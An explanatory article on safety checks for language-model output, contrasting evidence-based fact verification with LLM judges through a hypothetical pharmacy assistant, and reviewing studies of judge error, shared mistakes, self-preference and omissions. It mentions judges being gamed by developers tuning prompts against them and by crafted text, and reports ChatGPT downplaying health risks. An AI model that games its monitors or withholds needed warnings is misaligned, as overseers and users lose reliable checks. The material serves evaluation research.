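# Retrieval and Fact Verification Instead of LLM Judges for Safety Checks

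## What a safety check is and what can carry it out

A safety check is a test that software runs on an AI system's output, before or after it reaches a user, to catch content that could cause harm. Products that rely on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, need these tests because LLMs write fluently even when what they write is false. A checker is the whole system that returns a verdict on an output. Very often it is a second LLM instructed to grade the first one's work, which researchers call an LLM judge. The alternative is to compare the output with a source outside any model, such as a registry, a drug label, a company's own records, or a web page.

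In a hypothetical example, a customer who takes a blood thinner asks a pharmacy chain's online health assistant about a painkiller for a sore back. The assistant's answer includes a maximum daily dose, a statement that the painkiller does not interact with the blood thinner, a journal citation with a DOI (the permanent identifier that a publisher registers for an article), a helpline number, a report that the manufacturer recalled one brand of the tablets last week, and a reassurance that the customer does not need a doctor. Any of the six could be wrong, and most could hurt someone if they were. Detecting a wrong phone number would take a different kind of check from detecting a misplaced reassurance.

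### Before the answer appears, or afterwards

A safety check can run after the model finishes an answer and before the user sees it. NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking*, a manual page for the company's guardrail software, describes a typical one. The software puts the answer and the retrieved documents into a prompt, asks a language model whether the documents support the answer, yes or no, and converts the reply into a score between 0 and 1. If the score is below 0.5, the assistant refuses to respond. If the grading model reaches its output limit before giving a verdict, the software returns 0 and blocks the answer, so a block does not always mean that the check found a fault.

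Amazon's cloud division sells a similar check. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the developer picks a threshold, say 0.7, and decides whether to block answers that score lower or only report them. If an assistant shows text as it produces it, an answer that misses the user's question can appear in full before the check marks it as irrelevant. One response is to check while the model is still writing. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that repeatedly score an unfinished answer and raise an alarm once the score drops below a threshold. When the simplest monitors caught a wrong solution to a mathematics problem, they did so about halfway through it. An alarm can stop the model, pass the case to a stronger checker or call in a person.

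Other checks run later, on logged answers. Microsoft's Foundry platform, for example, offers developers a service that evaluates a sample of live traffic and sends an alert when outputs fail a quality threshold or contain harmful content. This comes too late for the pharmacy's customer, who has already read the answer, but it can still reveal that the assistant has been giving out a helpline number that no longer works.

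### Claims, evidence and entailment

The pharmacy's answer as a whole is neither true nor false, because it contains six different things. So most evidence-based checkers start by splitting an answer into claims. A claim is one statement, understandable on its own, that evidence could show to be true or false. Whole sentences are too coarse a unit because one sentence can mix supported and unsupported information. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies of people did so.

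To count a sentence as understandable on its own, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, require that a reader can interpret it knowing only when it was said. "He was 25 years old" fails because "he" is unidentified. "George Harrison was 25 years old" also fails, because he was 25 for only one year and the sentence gives no date. In the pharmacy's answer, "they recalled it last week" would need a manufacturer, a product and a date before anyone could look it up. Some sentences are never turned into claims. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) limit their checker to statements about a single event or state, and skip advice, fiction and opinion.

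Retrieval is the search for passages that bear on a claim. A component called the verifier then determines whether a retrieved passage entails the claim, meaning that the claim would be true if the passage were. In practice researchers use a looser standard than logicians do, and ask whether an ordinary reader of the passage would conclude that the claim holds. The verifier usually needs three possible results, because a passage can support a claim, contradict it or leave it open. For example, a sentence that describes Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, since a person can hold two citizenships. In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) told their annotators to mark such cases as lacking enough information.

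Grounding checks and open-world fact verification differ in where the evidence comes from. In a grounding check, the system already has the documents (the pharmacy's own leaflets, for instance), and the checker tests whether they support the answer. In open-world fact verification, the checker must first find evidence, usually on the web, and there may be none. In a study by Song and colleagues, annotators compared 320 claims with Google results and could neither confirm nor refute about 42% of them.

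### "Supported by this document" and "true"

Rashkin and colleagues count a statement s as supported by a source P if a reader can affirm the sentence "According to P, s". They leave the quality of P to separate measures. Min and colleagues likewise count a claim as supported or not by a chosen source, and do not try to settle whether it is universally true.

A grounding check can therefore pass a false statement or fail a true one. If the pharmacy's leaflet is an old edition with a dose that regulators have since lowered, an answer that repeats the leaflet passes. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a service that can also rewrite an answer to match its source. In Microsoft's example, it changes a patient's name from Kevin to Jane because the source has Jane. If the source were wrong, the service would replace a correct name with a wrong one, which is presumably why Microsoft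 tells developers to keep their sources accurate and current. True statements can also fail. AWS treats any new information in an answer as ungrounded, so a correct helpline number counts against the answer if it appears in none of the supplied documents.

Product manuals blur the distinction between accuracy and faithfulness to the evidence. NVIDIA describes a score of 1 as meaning that the response is accurate, but the scoring prompt restricts the model to the supplied evidence. A score of 1 can therefore only mean that the response is faithful to whatever the system retrieved.

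### Four kinds of checker

Checkers differ in how much of their work a language model does, from none to all of it.

In an exact lookup, ordinary software takes an identifier out of the answer and looks for it in a record. It can check whether a DOI is in the registry, or whether a phone number matches the one a helpline publishes. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model that might write any text at all, software can enforce a rule with no misses and no false alarms if and only if a single algorithm can tell, for every possible output, whether it breaks the rule. "Every DOI in the answer must appear in this copy of the registry" meets that condition, but nobody has such an algorithm for "No answer may mislead a patient." Rules that can be checked exactly cover very little. For example, an answer can cite a real DOI for a finding that appears nowhere in the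 article.

A small entailment classifier is a model trained only to score how well a passage supports a claim. It could compare the dose in the answer with the dose in the leaflet. NVIDIA's *AlignScore Integration* describes a classifier based on RoBERTa, a text-reading model that is tiny by present standards. The classifier took about 45 milliseconds per check when loaded in memory. Microsoft also built its grounding check on a custom model tuned for entailment. The company said that simply asking an LLM whether an answer was grounded had missed too many unsupported claims, though this is a vendor's account of its own product and deserves some caution.

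A large general-purpose LLM can also check a claim against retrieved evidence. Software runs a search, pastes the results into a prompt and asks the model whether they support the claim. This is the natural choice for last week's recall, provided the search finds the manufacturer's notice. In newer versions, the model also chooses what to look up next. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) calls these agentic judges, and one of its examples is checking a claimed dosage against current prescribing information.

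The last option is a large model judging from memory, which is what "LLM judge" means unless something else is specified. You et al. write its verdict as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the output under review and C is whatever context the developer supplies, such as a grading scheme or a reference answer. When C contains no evidence, the judge can draw only on its training, so it can't account for a recall issued last week. It can, however, return a verdict on anything, including the reassurance about not needing a doctor, which no registry lists. NVIDIA offers a variant that generates two extra answers to the same question and asks a model whether the original agrees with them. This is easy to mistake for an evidence check because the prompt has a slot for context, as in a grounding check, but the software fills that slot with more output from the same model.

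ChatGPT's estimates of how much of a biography was supported came much closer to human estimates when it could read retrieved passages. Min and colleagues paid people to check biographies against Wikipedia, then gave models the same job with and without those passages. For biographies by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, people put the supported share at 42.5%, while ChatGPT put it at 82.1% from memory and 47.6% with Wikipedia passages. For ChatGPT's own biographies, people put the share at 58.3%, while ChatGPT put it at 90.1% from memory and 65.1% with passages.

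With a much smaller model of 7 billion parameters, however, retrieval moved the estimate for InstructGPT from 49.6% to 56.6%, further from the human figure. The closer estimate from memory is little evidence that the model could judge claims, since labelling them at random would have given 50%, and from memory it also ranked the most accurate of the three systems last. These models date from 2023, and the sizes of the gaps are no guide to current ones. For current models too, retrieval helps only as far as the verifier can use what it retrieves.

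Most retrieval-based fact checkers contain an LLM, often in more than one place. In Song and colleagues' VeriScore, one language model extracts the claims, Google supplies the search results, and a language model gives the verdict. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the same pipeline with GPT-5. *Hallucination to Truth* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 64 studies of fact-checking, but it included only studies that used LLMs, so its count doesn't show what share of all checkers use them. Even a small entailment classifier is a language model. Replacing the judge with retrieval therefore usually leaves a model in place but changes what it may rely on, and that model can still share errors with the one it checks.

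### Where the parts came from

Automated fact-checking relied on very small datasets (one from 2014 held 106 claims) until Thorne and colleagues released FEVER in 2018. Annotators wrote its 185,445 claims by extracting and altering facts from Wikipedia, then labelled them as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The baseline system searched only Wikipedia for evidence, selected sentences from the pages it retrieved and ran an entailment model. It got both label and evidence right 31.87% of the time. LLM judges were developed for a different problem, the cost of having people rate chatbots. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But people's preference for one answer over another does not establish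 that either is true or safe. FActScore, one of the first automatic factuality scores for long answers, appeared within weeks of that result and used Wikipedia as its source. In 2024, SAFE applied the same idea with Google Search, and VeriScore then limited checking to claims that evidence can settle.

### Counting a checker's mistakes

Suppose the invented health assistant gives 10,000 answers a day and 200 of them contain a harmful error. The base rate, the share of outputs that are bad before any check, is 2%. A checker then sorts the day's answers like this:

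| | Bad answers | Good answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Passed | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is the share of bad answers that the checker flags: 180 of 200, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of good answers that it wrongly flags: 490 of 9,800, or 5%. Both sound respectable. But precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 180 of 670, about 27%. Nearly three out of four flags land on a good answer, simply because there are so many more good answers to be wrong about. With detection rate d, false positive rate f and base rate b,

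precision = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b)).

Raise the base rate to 20% and leave the checker alone, and precision climbs to about 82%. This is why a precision figure from a benchmark rarely transfers to a product. In FEVER's test set, for instance, refuted claims make up a third of the total, and few pharmacies would keep an assistant that was wrong that often. Schirmer and colleagues show how to choose a threshold that keeps the false positive rate under a chosen limit, and that limit alone still leaves precision undetermined. (The word has a second use in this literature. The "factual precision" that FActScore reports is the share of an answer's claims that the source supports, which describes the answer and not the checker.)

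Error rates also depend on whether they are measured per claim or per answer. Suppose a checker tests each of the six statements in the pharmacy's answer separately, with a 5% false positive rate on each, and blocks the answer if any one fails. If the errors were independent, the checker would block a correct answer with probability 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true figure would probably be lower, but a checker with a low false positive rate per claim can still block many good answers.

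## When a model is a poor grader of another model

An LLM judge's detection rate depends on whose mistakes it has to find. A judge might catch 90% of the errors that people planted in a test set, the same rate as in the pharmacy example, but far fewer of the errors that another language model makes, if both models learned the same false things. Critics also say that LLM judges favour their own writing, lack the facts, apply safety rules badly, and save less human work than they seem to. People often group these complaints together as "circularity", but some are much better supported than others.

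### Shared errors

Suppose that 5% of an assistant's answers are wrong, or 500 out of 10,000. If a judge misses 20% of wrong answers, whatever produced them, then 100 get through, which is 1% of all answers. Now suppose that the assistant and the judge both learned an outdated dose from the same web pages, and that the judge therefore misses 60% of this assistant's errors. Then 300 get through, or 3%. The judge's benchmark score would not show the difference if the wrong answers in the benchmark came from somewhere else. A second judge that missed 20% of wrong answers independently of the first would reduce the 100 to 20, but one that had learned exactly the same errors as the first would not reduce the 300 at all.

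*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. It used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford. Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right, so the comparison covered only questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On the Hugging Face data, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Helm, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random.

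Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people who take the same test presumably cluster on the tempting ones too. Part of the 42% and the 60% therefore reflects the questions rather than the models. The clustering is still a problem for anyone who relies on a judge, since tempting falsehoods are the ones a judge most needs to catch.

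Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for grading all the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong. This method is cruder than real judging, where the judge reads the answer and may recognise a correct one that it would not have produced.

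Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, came closer to real use. They put 8,707 questions to 39 models, once as multiple choice and once as open questions, and had nine judges mark the open answers right or wrong from their own knowledge. The multiple-choice answers showed how similar each model was to each judge. The measure of similarity has the form

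κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. The correction matters. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²), so raw agreement of 82% is no sign that they think alike. The measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and takes account of the probability that each model gave to each option.

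Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges they tested gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. Accuracy explains part of this, but after they controlled for it, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B, from a different company, as 67% correct, although Llama had done better on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%. A separate comparison of 130 models found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The researchers measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, and they did not show that similarity causes the higher scores.

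Using a judge from another company probably helps, but the trend towards similar mistakes across models limits how much. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a project on grading long reports automatically, found that its method withstood a test for circularity when it combined a judge from a different model family with explicit grounding in documents. However, that result doesn't show how much the different family and the documents each contributed.

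Panels of judges have the same weakness. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several safety judges with human labels and found that for some kinds of request the judges were wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously. When all the other judges had misjudged an output, the remaining one was right as little as 17% of the time, far below its overall accuracy. If the judges' errors had been independent, its accuracy would have been the same whether or not the others were wrong.

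None of this gives a figure for the newest models. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, which shrinks the 5% in the example above. If their remaining mistakes are more alike, the 60% grows. The number of errors that get through could rise or fall, and a company can only find out by having people label a sample of the answers its judge passed.

### Circularity, strong and weak

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) takes the argument from shared errors much further. It claims that using one language model to judge another is circular by construction, because the judge's output is the same kind of thing as the output it is meant to justify, and that no better model or calibration can fix this. That argument is too strong, since it would also mean that a doctor could never give a second opinion on another doctor's diagnosis. A second opinion is useful to the extent that its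 errors are independent of the first's, and researchers can measure the degree of independence, as Kim and Goel and their colleagues did.

In *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?*, Laura Dietz argues that a judging prompt usually mirrors the prompt that produced the output, so the grader shares the blind spots of the system it grades. She stresses that the failure is silent, because the scores look high and nothing on the dashboard suggests a problem. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes a related fault, in which information from the judge leaks into the system under test. In the pharmacy's case, a developer might try dozens of versions of the assistant's instructions and keep whichever one the judge flags least. Only some of the improvement would be real, since some would come from answers that happen to suit this judge. Developers can measure the damage by having people grade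 the same systems and checking how far the human ranking differs from the judge's.

*Insider Knowledge* (2026) reports that UMBRELA, an LLM-based tool that people relied on to rate search results, had agreed well with human raters but stopped being reliable once systems and judge were entangled in this way. A checker that looks up DOIs is much harder to game, because even an assistant tuned against the registry can pass only by citing DOIs that exist.

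### Self-preference

Self-preference is the tendency of a judge to rate its own output above equally good output from another model. Counting how often a judge picks its own answer is a poor measure of this, because a strong model's answer may be the better one. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared each judge's choices with a reference verdict from three other strong models. The reference verdicts were a rough standard, matching human choices on 74 of 100 items.

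The very small Qwen2.5-0.5B chose its own answers 41.7 percentage points more often than the reference did, but for the 14-billion-parameter version the excess was only 2.1 points. Writing style accounted for some of the bias in other models. When a different model rewrote both answers in the same style, the excess for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, questioned whether a judge's excess votes for its own answers have much to do with who wrote them. A judge that got a question wrong is likely to be confused about which of two answers is right, whoever wrote them. So they took cases in which the judge's own answer was the worse one, replaced it with an equally bad answer from another model, and measured how often the judge voted for the replacement. They counted as self-preference only the difference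 between that rate and the rate at which the judge voted for its own answer. Across 37,448 comparisons, ordinary confusion accounted for an average of 89.6% of the effect that earlier methods had measured.

The remaining preference for their own wrong answers was concentrated in certain models, and larger models tended to show more of it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, Llama-3.1-8B voted for its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, only 0.3 percentage points more often than for other models' wrong answers. Llama-3.3-70B voted for its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time, 23.3 points more often than for other models', though this result comes from only 58 questions.

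This seems to contradict the finding that bias shrinks with size, but the two teams averaged over different sets of questions. Chen and colleagues included every question, and a large model's vote for itself is often correct because its answer is often the better one. Roytburg and colleagues included only the questions where the model's answer was worse. A large model may rarely give the worse answer but still tend to prefer it when it does.

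Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model picked 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, then rated all the selections. Because the models wrote no text, a judge could not recognise its own style. Self-preference disappeared after the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. But scores averaged about 4.9 out of 7 when the prompt described a selection as the judge's own, against 4.5 when it credited another language model, whether or not the description was true. Rating story ingredients is very different from checking doses, but the finding suggests the easy precaution of leaving the author's identity out of the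 judge's prompt.

Self-preference probably matters less for safety checks than the attention it gets suggests. A safety check usually examines one output rather than choosing between rivals, and a wrong dose is just as bad for the customer whether the judge passed it through error or self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues' result does change the remedy, because hiding which model wrote an output can't correct an error made because the judge lacks the right answer.

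### Facts that the judge cannot see

Suppose that the pharmacy's helpline number worked yesterday and the phone company disconnected it this morning. The judge reads the same answer on both days and has the same training, so apart from random variation it will give the same verdict, which will be wrong on one of the two days. A more capable model would have the same problem.

You et al. call this a closed-world limit, meaning that the verdict depends on information found neither in the text the judge is given nor in the judge's own knowledge. The missing information can be a published fact or the state of some system. For example, an AI agent's report that it has cancelled a duplicate prescription may look correct even though the prescription is still active in the database.

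*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured how much a judge misses when it can't see the source material. In one example, a user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to say. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs, understandably, since the answer was careful and did not guess. When the same judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

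They then ran three judges on a large set of claims, with and without the source documents. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of good items that the judge does not flag, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but even the best judge without documents did far worse than the worst judge with them.

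The comparison is a little unfair to the judges that worked from memory. The labels in this dataset record whether a particular document supports a claim, which nobody can know without seeing the document. A judge asked whether the claims were true could have made more use of its training. The figures therefore show how badly a judge does at a grounding check when it cannot see the document, and they probably exaggerate its weakness on well-known facts. Kumar and colleagues, who work at a company called Hosho, also report that most of the numerical predictions they wrote down in advance failed, although the comparison does not depend on those predictions.

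A judge without the facts can also do harm if a system acts on its complaints. In a test of instruction following, a model revised its answers on the advice of a judge that could not see the instructions, and the share of requirements the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. When the researchers told the model to revise without feedback, the share instead rose to 87%. Few real judges see so little, but the damage was nearly as great when the judge could see the user's request and lacked only the detailed constraints. Judges often lack a company's internal policy in the same way, because it is in instructions they never receive.

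The natural remedy is to give the judge the documents or let it search the web. It then no longer judges from memory, and the closed-world argument applies only to what it fails to find. But it can still misread the documents. Even with the right document in the prompt, the judges in this experiment were wrong on roughly a fifth of cases, by the balanced measure.

### Judging safety itself

So far the judge's task has been to tell true from false, but many safety judges must instead decide whether a request or an answer breaks a policy. Developers usually write the policy into the prompt and assume that the judge will apply it. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on 13 judges, mostly by having them classify users' requests as safe or unsafe.

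Leaving the policy out made almost no difference to accuracy, apparently because the judges had already learned a notion of safety in training that resembled the researchers' standard policy. The researchers then changed the rules. One new policy classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any sexual content as unsafe. A stricter one classed any mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even a request for resources on self-harm. On a set of requests in four languages, these changes should have reversed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges reversed about 5%.

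When the researchers gave the same rules but asked for "class 1" or "class 2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe", the judges changed their verdicts more than twice as readily, so misunderstanding was not the main cause. The word "safe" seems to trigger a boundary fixed in training. A pharmacy that writes its own policy on discussing overdoses may end up enforcing the policy of the lab that trained its judge. Neutral labels are an easy partial fix, but they also make the judge easier to mislead.

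The judges did better with new facts than with new rules. For 194 English requests containing slang or events from after July 2024, a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score (which combines precision and detection rate) by 0.06. On the requests in four languages, explanations of local terms did not consistently help, and the judges kept more than 70% of their verdicts. The explanations did not change which verdict was correct, so keeping a verdict was not necessarily a mistake, and Alloula and colleagues think that most of the judges already knew the terms.

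How well judges agree depends heavily on the kind of harm. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges rate a model's answers to two groups of questions. One group covered violence, crime and similar topics, and the other covered automated decisions about people and advice in regulated fields such as finance. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement.

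| Is the response safe? (English) | Raw agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Violence, crime and similar | 92% | 0.60 |
| Regulated advice and automated decisions | 74% | −0.04 |

An agreement of 74% is low given how often most of the judges said "safe". Judges that call nearly everything safe will agree most of the time even if they can't recognize unsafe advice. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice as unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not be giving it. Both this policy and the more permissive one are defensible. The study found that the judges were inconsistent, but it can't determine which of them was right because it had no human labels, and people might have disagreed as well.

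The researchers also read a sample of verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model was better at detecting what an answer contained than what it left out. It repeatedly had trouble with answers that predicted something like a credit score in a single flat sentence, without any warning. In one case, it marked the Hindi translation of an answer unsafe because it lacked a warning, but passed the English original, which lacked it too. Such omissions matter in medicine, where an answer can be dangerous because it fails to mention an interaction.

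A judge that does well on one kind of output may do badly on another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected 6,642 human labels on outputs from models under attack, which often read differently from the text developers had used to test their judges. Four specialised safety judges performed close to chance on these outputs. The judges were older systems, and the dataset contained only outputs that another judge had already flagged, so the easy cases were missing. Judges may do better on ordinary traffic, but high agreement with people on a standard test may not hold when the model or its users change. People can also manipulate judges by writing text designed to win a favourable verdict.

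### How much human labelling a judge can save

The pharmacy could measure how often its assistant is wrong by paying pharmacists to label a sample of answers. Since a judge is cheaper than a pharmacist, it could instead pay for only a few hundred labels, have a judge score a hundred thousand answers, and use the labelled ones to correct the judge's bias. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

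The reason is easiest to see when every answer is simply right or wrong. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. With unlimited free verdicts, the best correction reduces the labels needed for a given margin of error from n to n(1 − ρ²). Suppose that the assistant is right 90% of the time and that the judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. A judge can achieve this by passing everything, in which case ρ is 0 and it saves nothing. The most informative judge with the same accuracy catches every bad answer, and all its mistakes are false alarms. Even then ρ² is only 0.44, and a task that needed 1,000 labels still needs 556. If assistant and judge both have error rate e, this best case is

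ρ² = (1 − 2e) / (2(1 − e)),

which stays below one half however small e becomes. By contrast, a judge whose verdicts were right 98% of the time about the same assistant could, at best, bring the 1,000 labels down to about 185.

Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings in their experiments than the theorem allows. This limit on savings matters most for the newest models, for which no better judge exists. It doesn't apply when a strong model judges a much weaker one, as when a company runs a cheap model for customers and an expensive one for quality control. The limit also applies only to estimating an error rate, so a mediocre judge may still be useful for blocking individual answers.

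A company that already knows its judge's error rates can put them to work. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds them into the estimate instead of taking verdicts at face value. In the simplest form of this idea, if a judge with detection rate d and false positive rate f flags a share q of all answers, the true share of bad answers is

b = (q − f) / (d − f).

In the pharmacy example, the checker flagged 6.7% of answers, with d = 90% and f = 5%, and the formula recovers the true base rate of 2%. But when errors are rare, the estimate is very sensitive to the false positive rate. If that rate were really 6%, the same 6.7% of flags would imply a base rate of about 0.8%, less than half the original estimate. Since a judge's errors also depend on which model it is grading, Kim and colleagues advise calibrating it against true answers separately for each pair of model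 and judge, which again requires human labels.

### What judges do well, and what evidence adds

Judges became popular for good reasons. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed closely with people, and Alloula and colleagues acknowledge that this finding has held up for strong models on other standard tests. In the Canadian study, the six judges agreed closely on whether an answer to a violent request was a refusal, with an alpha of 0.90 in English. Despite her criticism, Dietz considers language models very reliable at checking whether an answer contains a particular piece of information that a human expert listed as essential.

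LLM judges do best with coarse questions. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes an earlier project in which GPT-4 graded answers on a ten-point scale. Compared with human scores, its grades fell into only three distinguishable groups. A pharmacy that blocked answers scoring below 7 would be relying on a distinction such a judge could not make, but the labels "clearly fine", "doubtful" and "clearly bad" might work.

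When a verdict depends on a fact that is in neither the text nor the judge's training data, using a better judge is no substitute for looking the fact up. This is a matter of logic, so it will remain true as models improve. The argument from shared errors also supports using outside evidence, though it is empirical and weaker. A DOI registry isn't built from the web pages the assistant was trained on, so its errors have little reason to coincide with the assistant's. A web search is less independent, since it may return the page that misled both models.

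A checker that uses evidence may not make fewer mistakes overall. Its verifier can fail to use the evidence it receives, and some harmful answers contain no false statement that a record could contradict. For example, the assistant told its customer that there was no need to see a doctor. Whether that was reckless depends on what the customer had said about the back pain, what the assistant failed to ask, and how much risk a pharmacy should accept on someone else's behalf. LLM judges don't settle this either, since the six judges agreed no better than chance on advice in regulated fields.

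## Which safety questions evidence can settle

A developer who has listed everything an assistant must not do can sort the list before choosing any checker. The most useful test is to ask whether an answer could break a rule even if every statement in it were true. "Never state a wrong dose" fails this test, because only a false statement can break it. "Never insult a customer" passes. The whole procedure looks like this:

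1. Apply the test to each rule. If only a false statement could break the rule, go to step 2. Otherwise, go to step 3.
2. Name the source that would show a statement to be false, and find out who keeps it up to date. The drug label settles a dose, the statute book exposes an invented law, and a helpline's own website exposes a dead number. If nobody can name a source, a fact checker will have nothing to work with.
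3. Try to restate the rule, or part of it, as a question of fact. "Don't leave out important warnings" is vague, but "every answer about this painkiller must mention the risk of bleeding" is something a checker can test.
4. Give whatever remains to an LLM judge or a person.
5. For every rule, write down the worst that could happen if the checker missed a violation.

### Harm without a false statement

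Abuse and encouragement of self-harm often contain no claim to check, so a fact checker returns no verdict on them. Breaches of privacy are worse, because the checker may approve them. If the pharmacy's assistant tells a caller which drugs her neighbour takes, a fact checker will find a match in the prescription records and return "supported". If someone who has said she wants to die asks how many tablets would kill her, the checker would flag the answer only if the number were wrong. A developer therefore can't treat "supported" as permission to send an answer. Records can still help protect privacy, because software can check whether the prescription in an answer belongs to the customer who is logged in.

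Few safety rules are about facts, as the categories of a typical guard model (a language model trained to flag harmful inputs and outputs) show. IBM lists 13 built-in criteria for its Granite Guardian models. Nine concern harmful or uncooperative behaviour: general harm, social bias, jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules), violence, profanity, sexual content, unethical behaviour, going along with a harmful request, and evasiveness. Two concern relevance, and one concerns faulty calls to other software. Only groundedness, IBM's name for a grounding check, concerns factual claims. Ollama, which distributes models, lists much the same capabilities for the newer version 4.1.

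The training labels for harm and groundedness were also produced differently. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2025) describes how three people labelled each example for harm, and the researchers combined the votes by two rules. One counted an example as unsafe if two people said so, the other if only one did, so the same text could be safe under one rule and unsafe under the other. For groundedness, the researchers had a model write answers that were incorrect given a passage, and anyone can check those labels by reading the passage.

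None of the built-in criteria covers a wrong dose that an assistant gives from memory when no document is supplied. Developers can add their own criteria, but the guard model would then also be judging the dose from memory.

For assistants that people use as friends or partners, almost none of the safety questions are factual. In *AICompanionBench*, Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) sorted 2,123 conversations with the companion app Replika into eight harmful categories and a harmless one. Checking against a reference work could catch only some of the lies that fall under "manipulation". LLM judges are the usual tool for these conversations, but across 20 models, the share of harmless conversations wrongly flagged ranged from 3% to 90%. These conversations were unusually hard to judge, since at least four of six models had flagged each one during an earlier screening. Ordinary conversations would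 presumably cause fewer false alarms.

### Omissions

Every statement in the pharmacy's answer could be correct, and the answer could still omit that back pain with numbness between the legs is an emergency. A fact checker checks only the claims an answer contains, so it can't detect a missing one. Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, call omission an outstanding problem and say the only way to check for it is to compare the output with the source material by hand.

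Omissions are common in medical advice. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) studied conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. One author read 128 conversations that a language model had rated high-risk. In 56, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to a professional or played down how serious the problem was. Incorrect or harmful advice appeared in 61, but that group also includes missing warnings, so probably fewer contained a false statement.

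A checklist can turn an omission into a question of fact. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, listed possible actions for 100 cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9, and a system made an error of omission if it failed to recommend an action rated 7 or higher. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. A language model compared the advice with the lists and agreed with physicians about as closely as they agreed with one another. However, it often counted an action as missing when the advice implied it without stating it.

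Creating the lists took 29 physicians and 12,747 ratings. A pharmacy could create similar lists only for its most common or most dangerous questions. Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical system that recommended nothing, and found potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than for any real system. Blocking an answer is therefore not automatically the safe choice, at least when the user has no other source of help.

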